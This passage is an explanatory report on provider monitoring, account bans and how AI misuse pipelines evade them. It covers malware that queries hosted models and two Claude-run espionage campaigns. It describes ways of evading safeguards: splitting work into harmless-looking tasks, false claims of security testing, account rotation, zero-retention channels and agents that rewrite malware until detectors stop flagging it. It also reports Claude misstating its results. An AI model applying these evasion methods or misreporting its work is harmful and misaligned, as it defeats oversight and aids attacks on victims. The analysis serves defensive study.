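# Provider monitoring and account bans as a weak point of AI misuse pipelines

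## How misuse pipelines depend on AI providers, and how providers cut them off

A misuse pipeline is a chain of scripts, prompts, tools and people built for a harmful task, such as fraud, propaganda, spying, hacking or weapons work, in which an AI model does one or more of the steps. In many documented cases, the people running the pipeline don't have their own copy of the model. They use it through a provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs the model on its computers and sells access over the internet. The provider can therefore read what the pipeline sends and receives, keep a record of it and close the account.

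Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases in which the company caught people misusing its Claude models, describes one such pipeline. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake local news sites. Its software used Claude to rewrite real news stories with a slant for a particular country and political side, and to invent some articles outright. Every prompt specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links, so that a program could publish the answers automatically. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 300 fake accounts on X spread them.

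Anthropic had several chances to detect the operation: when the account was opened, in each request, and in the similarity of thousands of requests built on one template. It could refuse a single request or close the account. Once an article had been sent to the website, Anthropic could follow the operation only through public sources, like any other researcher. Banning the agency ended the supply of new articles from Claude, but removing the existing ones was up to the web hosts and X.

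### What happens to a request

Requests to an AI provider are tied to an account. People using a chat page log in, and programs send an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Before reading the prompt, the provider can check the network address, the payment details and whether the traffic comes from a country it serves. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail this check.

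All of this identifies the account's owner, who may not be the person using it. Iranian state propagandists got around Anthropic's block on their country with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then named their own institutions in conversation with Claude. Stolen keys are a harder problem. Anthropic points out that they give a thief cover as well as free computing, because the activity appears under the victim's name. Resellers, who sell access to a provider's models, often without permission and through fake or stolen accounts, can put a dozen unrelated customers behind one login.

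Providers normally store requests and answers for a limited time. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. Flagged material is kept longer. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. An investigator who has found one bad request can use the logs to see what else the account did. Logs are much less useful against a patient operator, because if nothing is flagged, the records of a slow project's early steps may be deleted before the later steps happen.

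Misuse classifiers are automated systems that flag or block harmful-looking requests and answers, both in live traffic and in stored records. These classifiers and the model's own refusals, which are a separate layer, work best when the harm is plain from the text, and people who run misuse pipelines know this. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but the safeguards were less consistent once the developer split the project into small, innocent-looking web-development jobs. A Russian procurement manager evading export controls asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lookups, any of which someone doing legitimate purchasing might also request.

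Sometimes a provider cannot detect misuse by reading individual conversations. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary role-playing product. The deception was in what the studio told its users and charged them for, which did not appear in any single conversation.

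Providers can detect more misuse by examining many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, and notes that espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. This doesn't always reveal intent. In some of its biology cases, Anthropic could read the work but couldn't tell from the text whether the user meant to make a medicine or a poison. It concluded that the most capable biology services should go only to users whose legitimacy it has checked.

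Human investigators get involved late and have restricted access. For its strongest models, Anthropic lets only a small set of approved reviewers read retained conversations, through a controlled route such as an automated flag, and it records each time they do. Some cases begin with outside information instead. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

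Human investigators can also connect separate pieces of evidence. In the French case, they linked about 70 apparently independent sites to a single operator through shared web hosting, but they could not confirm which clients had paid for the articles.

The provider can then ban the account, or every account it can link to one operator. Linking matters because one operator may use many accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts for a script that wrote fake political news in batches. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, said it expected the operator to try again, and built detections based on the script's behaviour to recognise it on new accounts. Continuing with another account, provider or model after a block is called displacement. A ban that does not anticipate it may do little more than make the operator register again.

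Last, the provider may share web domains, account names, network addresses and descriptions of method with other companies and with authorities. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that was using Claude to write tweets in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous public opinion. Sharing matters more when a pipeline uses several suppliers at once. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so no provider could see the whole scheme in its own logs. A warning only helps if the company receiving it can monitor its traffic and is willing to act.

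### Traffic the provider does not keep

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier hold their documents, so providers offer them zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or answers after processing a request. Customers need approval to get it. Consumer ChatGPT plans never had it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

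Under a zero-retention agreement, classifiers still check live traffic, and Anthropic keeps their results and can store content where it needs to combat misuse. But these agreements make it harder to compare one request with another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing checks for such customers judged each interaction separately, which means work split into harmless-looking pieces can get through. Some operators seem to have noticed this weakness. A covert platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service sent its traffic through a zero-retention channel to hide the content.

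Providers spent much of 2026 trying to close this gap without losing the customers who depend on the arrangement. Starting June 9, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for business use of its strongest models, including use through other companies' clouds. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares this requirement with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. In OpenAI's approach, automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type and severity of an alert but none of the text.

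Anthropic has since moved partly in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and their own staff receive the flags. While that system rolls out, eligible customers may use even Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, with zero retention for their internal business applications. *Covered Models* says that live classifiers and enforcement still apply to these customers.

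These designs should work well against stolen keys, since the company that gets the alert is the victim and has good reason to act. They look weaker when the customer is the culprit, or a reseller who profits from the culprit, because the detailed alert then goes to someone with little reason to act on it. Providers have kept some protection against this. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer on particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff may then read flagged content. But OpenAI notifies the customer in writing first, which would give a guilty customer warning of the change.

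### Needing the model every time, or only to build

How much a ban disrupts an operation depends on what the operation uses the model for. The French news network had run-time dependence, meaning it needed the hosted model every time it acted, and it could not produce new articles without Claude or a substitute. An operation with build-time dependence needs the hosted model to create its tools, which then work without it.

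A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs local models on local machines, and Anthropic says that banning the consultant did not affect it. A weapons group in Yemen had also built an offline simulation toolkit before Anthropic banned its accounts.

Real operations often mix the two. The Bangladeshi script needed Claude for each batch of stories, but a second script scheduled the finished videos well in advance, so some could keep appearing after a ban. Tools also need repair after they are built. When the Yemeni group's test rocket apparently failed, its members asked Claude for an explanation within hours. A ban can therefore still deprive a group of engineering help after it has built a tool, even if the group keeps the tool.

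### Open weights and self-hosting

An operator who wants to avoid provider monitoring and bans may turn to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and, with suitable hardware, run. This removes the provider only if the operator self-hosts the model, meaning they run it on machines they control. Many companies rent out access to open-weight models on their own servers. Their customers still have an account and a key, and the host can log their traffic and cut it off, just as with a closed model.

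Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their Kimi and DeepSeek models and also sell hosted access to them. Anthropic found that both companies were forwarding some customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, thought it was using Kimi to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance, but the material went to Anthropic, an American company that could read it. If the customer had run a downloaded copy of Kimi instead, neither Moonshot nor Anthropic would have seen the material.

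A host that can log traffic doesn't necessarily check it for misuse, though. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved exchanges to train their own models, which is not evidence that either was looking for misuse. An operator who runs a misuse pipeline on a hosted open-weight model could be caught, but the likelihood depends on the host.

### Two claims about fragility

Reliance on providers may make harmful pipelines fragile. The best reason to think so is that all the operator's requests to the model pass through a company that can compare them, trace the accounts and block them all at once, often while the operation is still being built. A social media platform generally sees a propaganda campaign after publication, while the provider may already have the plans, target lists and drafts.

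One counterargument is that open-weight models remove this fragility, because nobody can recall a downloaded file and a self-hosted model has no account to close. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a suggestive case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, as part of a wider effort that used locally deployed models. The reports do not establish that a local model did the planning ChatGPT had refused to do. OpenAI learned of the campaign because the user was still using a hosted model to edit the reports.

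One reply to the second claim is that switching to a weaker model may bring the barrier back, because the operator escapes the ban but loses some of the ability that made the hosted model worth using. Anthropic describes a partly analogous case involving its own models. A researcher working on bird flu could get help only from the company's weakest class of models, because classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judges that this help was mostly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. That is the company's own estimate, and the models were closed.

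How far the reply holds will depend on how much less capable the best open-weight models are than the best hosted ones, and probably even more on the task. Rewriting news stories in 20 languages requires a much less capable model than finding an unknown flaw in a security product. A model well behind the frontier may be good enough for work like rewriting, in which case losing access to the hosted model is only an inconvenience.

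## Malware that carries a key to a hosted model

Some malware gets part of its code or commands from an AI model while running on a victim's computer. It sends the model a plain-language request over the internet and runs what comes back. A hosted model normally answers only requests that include a valid API key, so the attacker puts a key in the malware before distributing it.

Malware that carries a key to a hosted model is one of the clearest cases of run-time dependence. The French agency with the fake news sites kept its key on its own computers, where an operator can replace it minutes after a ban, but a malware author's key is copied onto other people's machines. Unless the author built in a way to replace it, cancelling the key cuts off every copy of the malware at once, including copies that no investigator has found. How much this hurts the attack depends on what the model was supplying,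 which in the documented cases is often not much.

### LameHug

In July 2025, Ukrainian government officials received emails that appeared to come from a ministry and contained a malicious program disguised as a PDF. CERT-UA, the country's computer emergency response team, named the program LameHug. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, links the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google, which tracks the malware as PROMPTSTEAL, reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that it was the first malware its analysts had seen querying a language model in a live operation.

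LameHug sent fixed requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. One request was for commands that collect information about the computer and its network, and another was for commands that copy the user's documents into a single folder. The malware ran the commands it received without checking them, then sent the results to a server the attackers controlled. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* reconstructed the commands from intercepted model replies and found that they used standard Windows tools for listing hardware and users and for copying files.

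Any competent Windows administrator could have written those commands. The model mostly helped APT28 avoid detection. The commands weren't in the file, so an antivirus scanner couldn't find them there, and a connection to Hugging Face looks like ordinary use of AI.

Hugging Face could have stopped LameHug by revoking its tokens, the platform's name for API keys. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, put the number of tokens at about 270, so a copy that could try several might have kept working after Hugging Face revoked one. It isn't clear how APT28 distributed the tokens. If each file held the full list, a single captured sample would have given Hugging Face every token it needed to revoke.

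Fishbein, in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, instead lists LameHug as having no embedded key, apparently because Splunk didn't report one. Simonovich's figure is probably better evidence because it comes from an analysis of the malware. Google also thinks that LameHug used tokens, and that they were likely stolen. If they were stolen, revoking them would also have interrupted the rightful owners' work.

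Another company besides Hugging Face may have been able to act. The addresses that Simonovich lists indicate that Hugging Face's service passed the text requests to Hyperbolic, which presumably ran the model. Alibaba could do nothing because it had already released the model's weights.

Neither Google nor Simonovich reports that anyone revoked the tokens. Google found newer samples that were more obfuscated and contacted the attackers' server in a different way, so APT28 was still developing the program.

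Even a complete revocation would probably have set APT28 back only modestly. It would have made the existing copies useless, but it couldn't have recovered documents the group already had. APT28 could then have written the commands into the next version. Or it could have downloaded the same Qwen model and run it on its own server, losing the cover of Hugging Face traffic but no capability. Simonovich thinks the campaign was a test of the technique, partly because the code was much simpler than APT28's usual work.

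### PROMPTFLUX and MalTerminal

PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in early June 2025, also used a model for concealment. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software, and it contained a key to Google's Gemini. Its author designed it to send Gemini its own source code and get back a rewritten version that antivirus products would not recognise. One variant prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole program and keep the key in each new version. The versions could look quite different to a scanner, but all would depend on the same key.

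Google runs Gemini, so it could cut off the model access of the malware it had analysed. It disabled the assets connected with the activity and used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model's refusals. This is the clearest example of a provider acting against a key inside malware, but the malware wasn't yet harming anyone. The malware's author had switched off the self-rewriting function and limited the number of calls to Gemini, and Google found no ability to compromise a network or device. Google did not report what the author did next.

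If PROMPTFLUX had been finished and in circulation, revoking its key would have stopped each copy from changing further, and antivirus companies could then have caught up with it. But the malware would have stayed on the infected computers, and its other functions, such as copying itself to USB drives, would presumably have kept working.

MalTerminal is a Windows program that lets its operator choose between ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It then has OpenAI's GPT-4 write the chosen code, so it cannot carry out either attack without a response from the model.

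OpenAI could have revoked MalTerminal's key, but a routine product retirement had already disabled the program by the time researchers presented it in September 2025. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* notes that it called an interface OpenAI had shut down in late 2023, which the researchers used to estimate its age. PROMPTFLUX's author seems to have anticipated this problem, because that program requested the "latest" release of a Gemini model instead of a fixed version.

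There is no evidence that anyone used MalTerminal against a victim. Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, reports that it may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised security testing. MalTerminal is the earliest known malware of this type, but LameHug is the first that researchers saw in a real attack.

### Hunting for keys and prompts

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found MalTerminal through a search. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro argue in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* that this design has a basic weakness. Antivirus products often recognise malware by fixed patterns in its code, which code written on the spot by a model doesn't have. But the malware needs a key and a prompt to obtain that code, and its developers usually put both in the file.

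The researchers searched VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Their first method used the recognisable format of each provider's keys. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain an encoded identifier. The researchers ran a rule matching these formats over a year's worth of files and found more than 7,000 samples containing more than 6,000 different keys.

Most of those files were harmless. Developers of ordinary software often leave keys in their programs by mistake, so the 7,000 figure is a better measure of careless programming than of malware. Even in a malicious file, a key doesn't prove that the program queries a model. In a similar search, Fishbein found several password-stealing tools that contained AI keys only incidentally.

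SentinelLABS therefore also searched programs for text structured like instructions to a model, and used a small language model to classify whether each prompt's purpose was malicious. Prompts are useful evidence because they describe in ordinary English what the program is meant to do, which an analyst would otherwise have to work out from compiled code. The search found MalTerminal, along with tools for finding people, discovering software flaws and inserting such flaws.

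A prompt helps investigators find malware, but a key can also help them disable it. The provider checks the key on every request, so once it cancels the key, requests using that key fail. If an analyst captures one copy of the malware and reports its key, the provider can cut off every other copy that uses it without knowing where those copies are. An antivirus update, by contrast, has to reach each infected machine.

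Providers may already be revoking some exposed keys automatically. Fishbein, an analyst at the security company Intezer, extracted 647 AI keys from files on VirusTotal and found that only three still worked, all of them Gemini keys in recently uploaded Android apps. She takes this as a strong sign that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke the ones they find.

That is plausible, but many of the files were old, so some owners may have replaced their keys themselves and other keys may have expired. The test also can't show how quickly the keys stopped working. This matters because a program like LameHug needs only a few successful requests on each computer, so a key that works for a week may be enough for the attacker.

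### Removing the key

PromptLock, a proof of concept built by researchers at New York University's engineering school, is ransomware that doesn't need a key to a hosted model. According to Dongaonkar's *AI Meets Ransomware*, it contains written prompts instead of ready-made ransomware code. It sends them to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. The model writes scripts that list the victim's files, copy them off the machine and encrypt them.

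OpenAI made the model that PromptLock uses, but it can't see or block PromptLock's requests because the model is self-hosted. Self-hosting also means the attacker has to find somewhere to run the model. LameHug could work on almost any office computer with an internet connection, but PromptLock uses a copy of Ollama on the infected machine, which Fishbein points out limits it to the victim's hardware. PromptLock's model has roughly 20 billion parameters (the "20b" in its name). These take up about 10 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each, and the computer needs enough memory to run them at a useful speed. Most office computers don't have a suitable model installed, and downloading one would be slow and fairly conspicuous.

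An attacker could instead run the model on a separate server and have the malware contact it. Defenders could then block the server's address and perhaps complain to its hosting company. The server is probably a weaker point of control than an API key, because attackers have long experience of moving between servers and many already need one to receive stolen data. A hosting company is also less likely than an AI provider to check the content of requests.

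PromptLock suggests that a fairly small model can write basic ransomware scripts, at least in a prototype with some unfinished functions. Malware like this still contains prompts even without a key, so SentinelLABS's second search method should still work on it.

### Newer families

Later malware has other ways to avoid relying on a single shared key. QUIETVAULT steals login tokens for software-development services, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. It needs no AI key of its own, and because each victim has their own AI account, no single revocation would affect every copy. The initial token theft doesn't appear to need a model.

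HONESTCUE, described in the February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, calls Gemini directly to get code for its second stage, which downloads and runs another piece of malware. The prompts are for short, ordinary-looking programs, and Google acknowledges that someone reading them without the context would be unlikely to consider them malicious. A misuse classifier might well let them through, and the provider may then have to learn from outside researchers that malware is using the key. Google thinks that one person or a small group made HONESTCUE, and that it was probably still a proof of concept.

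The most serious challenge to key revocation is PROMPTSPY, an Android program that gives attackers continuing access to a phone. The security company ESET identified it first, and the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examined it in more detail. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen and a goal, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes to perform. Gemini's output is more useful to an attacker than Qwen's was in LameHug, because it would be hard to write instructions in advance for every screen that might appear.

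PROMPTSPY starts with a built-in key, but its operators can send it a new one through the channel they use to control the phone. Cancelling the first key would interrupt the Gemini functions only until the operators sent a replacement. To cut the program off from Gemini for longer, defenders would also need to block the control channel, but the operators can change that channel's address too. Several other functions, including recording the victim's unlock pattern and obstructing attempts to uninstall the program, apparently work without Gemini.

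Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware in its Play store. Android's built-in protection blocks the known versions.

| Malware | Access to a model | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Built-in OpenAI key | None found |
| LameHug (PROMPTSTEAL) | About 270 Hugging Face tokens, by Simonovich's estimate | Attacks on Ukrainian officials |
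| PROMPTFLUX | Built-in Gemini key | In testing when Google disabled its assets |
| PromptLock | Open-weight model on the infected computer | University prototype |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools the victim already has | Google saw it in operations |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini keys that operators can replace | Google disabled its assets but described no victims |

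The design has become more varied, but there is little sign that it has become common. Of these seven families, Google reported only LameHug and QUIETVAULT as clearly in operational use, and neither needed a model for anything difficult. SentinelLABS called the use of such malware "limited and largely experimental" in September 2025. Google made a similar assessment in February 2026, although it expected more testing. PROMPTSPY is the best evidence since then that some developers are taking the approach seriously.

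By autumn 2026, Google was more concerned with autonomous frameworks in which several AI agents work together. The November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving to these frameworks from basic prompting. Google's May report had already described a suspected Chinese group using such tools against a Japanese technology firm. An attacker can run the agents from their own computers, some of them on open-weight models, and send commands to the victim's network as needed. If the agents use a hosted model, the provider can still see the traffic and cancel the key. But the key never reaches the victim's machine, so researchers can't extract it from a captured file, and the attacker can replace it as easily as any other customer.

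## Two espionage campaigns run through Claude

Two espionage groups ran AI agents this way through accounts on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic caught the first, which it considers a Chinese state-sponsored group, in September 2025. It described the second, which it links to Russia, a year later. Both groups depended on Claude at run time for most of their daily work, so losing their accounts should have hurt them badly. But both had stolen data before they lost access, and the Russian group may have had nearly six months to do it.

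### The Chinese campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which the company named GTG-1002, built a framework around Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs with little supervision. The framework tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one stage to the next and gathered results from separate sessions. Claude, acting as coordinator, broke each stage into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and other instances of Claude carried them out. These instances mostly used standard open-source security tools.

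Dividing the work also hid its purpose, as it did for the Iranian developer of surveillance malware. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity companies and were testing defences.

People chose the targets and made the main decisions, which were whether to break in, whether to use stolen passwords to move further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that each attack needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and getting into the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

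Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.)

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks failed because of these errors, or how many were still in progress when the bans began.

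*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (US House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), the record of a December 2025 hearing, gives the fullest account of the timing. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. One of its automated systems, which include classifiers and pattern-matching rules, flagged the activity, and human investigators took over immediately. Over the next ten days, they banned accounts as they found them.

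When a congressman asked why detection had taken two weeks, Graham said the group had hidden the origin of its traffic behind a private network, split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model. The group had also spread the work over many accounts, which probably helps explain why the bans took ten days. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

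The group had up to about 24 days between the first confirmed attack and the last ban, with fewer accounts towards the end. Its preparations must have started earlier, but Anthropic doesn't say when the group opened the accounts or how long it spent building the framework.

### What outsiders could check

Almost everything known about this campaign comes from Anthropic, and several security researchers complained about how little it published. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own systems. A consultant quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, objected that Anthropic hadn't given defenders any. The researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same criticism, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement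 a "marketing stunt".

Others doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic said. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not how often it complied, so Claude could have refused many requests and still done most of the work. Tentler's broader doubt is harder to answer, because only Anthropic has the logs.

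Anthropic notified affected organisations and shared indicators privately with partners, including other AI companies. But without published indicators, a victim that Anthropic had failed to identify couldn't search its own records for signs of the group.

Graham's sworn testimony filled some of the gaps. It gave the two-week figure and some of the grounds for blaming China, such as the fact that the operators kept Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and public holidays. But he was speaking for the company, and nobody outside it can check when the first attack took place.

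### The Russian campaign

Anthropic published more about the second group, GTG-20006, including indicators of compromise. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2026) investigated with help from Anthropic and OpenAI and described part of what appears to be the same campaign.

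Spies have usually had to write new malware once security products recognise the old. GTG-20006 automated this rewriting. Its AI agents checked whether security products were detecting the group's tools. If a product detected a tool, the agents found the part responsible, changed it and rebuilt the program, repeating this until the products no longer flagged it. The new version then went onto a disposable server for use against the next victims.

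Other workflows registered web addresses, set up phishing sites, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator mainly edited the "skills", reusable instructions that Claude Code followed to run each workflow.

Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden of each new detection from the attackers to the defenders. It gives no figures for how quickly the agents could rebuild a tool or how often they succeeded, and says only that attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

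The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It took email records from at least eight organisations and exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering the system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

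The group targeted some people indirectly by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirecting guests' traffic to its own servers. Claude helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data across the whole campaign.

### How long the Russian campaign ran

Anthropic says it disrupted all the cases in its report between December 2025 and August 2026. It doesn't say when GTG-20006 started using Claude, when Anthropic noticed the group or when it banned the accounts.

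Microsoft's dates are the best available clue. Microsoft attributes the hotel attacks to Storm-2945, its name for part of Midnight Blizzard, and says the group had been running AI-assisted operations since February 2026. The attacks started by early May and were still going on when Microsoft published its findings on 31 July. Anthropic and Microsoft are very likely describing the same people, because Anthropic refers to Microsoft's report for the hotel method and lists malware named CloudSyncSvc, which closely matches the "Cloud Sync Service" disguise Microsoft found.

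Not everyone agrees on who the attackers were. iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* reports that the security company ReliaQuest saw a resemblance to APT28, the group that CERT-UA linked to LameHug. This disagreement has little effect on the dates, which are based on Microsoft's observations of the attacks.

Those dates suggest a campaign of nearly six months, but Microsoft doesn't name the AI models involved, and the group may have used Claude for only part of that time. The timing and effect of the bans are also unclear. If the attacks were still running on 31 July, either Anthropic hadn't yet banned the accounts or the bans hadn't stopped the attacks.

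### What the bans took away

Both groups lost the labour Claude had been doing. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude let one GTG-1002 operator do the work of a ten-person team. Without a model, the group could still have run its scanners, but people would have had to read the results, choose the next step and write the code for each break-in. GTG-20006 would have had to return to rewriting its malware by hand whenever a security product detected it, which would have given defenders more time between versions.

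They also lost a place to prepare out of their victims' sight. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee, head of research at the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, argues that GTG-1002 carried out the opening stages of its attacks inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets' security teams couldn't see them. He is right about analysing flaws and writing code to exploit them, but less convincing about scanning, which sends traffic to the target's own network.

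Anthropic could see the hidden part. After the investigation, it improved its classifiers and shared its findings with other AI companies. If GTG-1002 prepared another attack the same way on a hosted model, the provider would be more likely to notice.

Both groups also lost some anonymity, because of the investigations rather than the bans. A victim sees only the attack on its own network, but Anthropic could compare a group's targets, methods and working hours across many accounts. Graham called this visibility an "enormous strategic advantage" because the Chinese group had to use an American company's model, which let the company catch it and tell the US government. Exposure probably harms state spies less than it harms criminals, since the spies' own government is unlikely to arrest them.

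### What the groups kept

The bans couldn't recover the data the groups had copied, and they didn't end the groups' access to the systems they had broken into. Claude had created backdoor accounts for GTG-1002, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' systems to other teams for longer-term spying. Those teams may not have needed Claude. Anthropic's warnings probably helped existing victims more than its bans did, because victims who were warned could find and close the backdoors.

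GTG-20006 had similar footholds. It had registered its own devices with victims' cloud accounts, and scheduled jobs automatically renewed its stolen access tokens. Some of its malware also blocked security updates on victims' computers, so a version might survive there even after security companies learned to recognise it.

Without a model, the group could probably still have used the control panel that Microsoft found behind the hotel attacks. Its menus let operators assemble new versions of the malware, choose how to disguise them and send updates to infected computers. Claude had helped to build the group's attack platform, but Microsoft describes no AI component in the panel, so this part of the operation probably had only build-time dependence. The group would have lost the agents that rebuilt its malware automatically, but it could still have produced new versions more slowly.

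The scaffolding presumably stayed on the groups' own machines as well. GTG-1002 had Claude keep detailed notes on every attack so that operators could resume after an interruption, and a new account or a different model could probably work from the same notes. The framework did little without a capable model, because Claude did most of the analysis. It also would not have been very hard to rebuild. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI reproduced much of the same scaffolding.

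Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft reports what either group did after the bans. Graham told the committee in general terms that sophisticated attackers were already preparing for the next model.

### Time to detection and time to harm

A ban prevents only future harm, and GTG-1002 could steal a victim's data quickly. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to break into a network and another two to six to extract and sort the contents of a database. Even if the steps in between took a full day, the group could have finished with its first victim more than a week before Anthropic detected it.

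Lee considers two weeks a fast response to such a complex operation, but he worries that detection is too slow relative to the attack. He relies partly on the figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had corrected downward, though his argument also holds at the lower rate.

The bans therefore came too late to prevent the theft from the first victims, but they could still protect organisations that the group hadn't yet reached. Automation reduces this benefit, because a group that attacks many targets in parallel gets through its list sooner. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the 30 targets the bans protected, since most attempts failed and some may have failed before the bans.

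Espionage also does damage over time, as the spies keep reading new mail and documents. A late ban can still prevent much of this damage if the spies can't keep collecting without the model, but it prevents less if they have installed backdoors or scheduled jobs that run without it, as both groups had to some extent. Slower detection gives them more time to install these.

If GTG-20006 used Claude from February until late July, it had roughly ten times as long before detection as GTG-1002 did. By the time Anthropic banned it, the group had already gained lasting access to several organisations and collected a large store of data. The bans may have prevented further attacks, but they mainly ended Claude's part in the campaign.

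Faster detection would help, but some attacks leave very little time. In one criminal case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. To protect that victim, a provider would have had to block requests as they arrived or ban the account almost immediately.

A provider has more time to act if it catches operators while they are still building their tools. GTG-20006 used Claude for much of that work, which gave Anthropic a chance to notice the group before it used the tools on a victim. But the evidence is weaker at this stage, because software that coordinates break-ins looks much like software for authorised security testing. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was prototyping early-detection systems for autonomous attacks. It hasn't published a detection time for GTG-20006,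 so outsiders can't tell whether those systems helped in that case.

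## Operations that replace banned accounts with fake, stolen or resold access

It is unknown what the two espionage groups did after their bans, but operators in several other cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report had prepared for losing access. They kept spare accounts, stole other people's keys or bought access from resellers.

袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史* ("A Short History of Claude Bans"), reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Only about 398,000 of these bans led to an appeal. Some legitimate users probably gave up without appealing, but the low rate suggests that most of the accounts were disposable.

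### One script and 29 accounts

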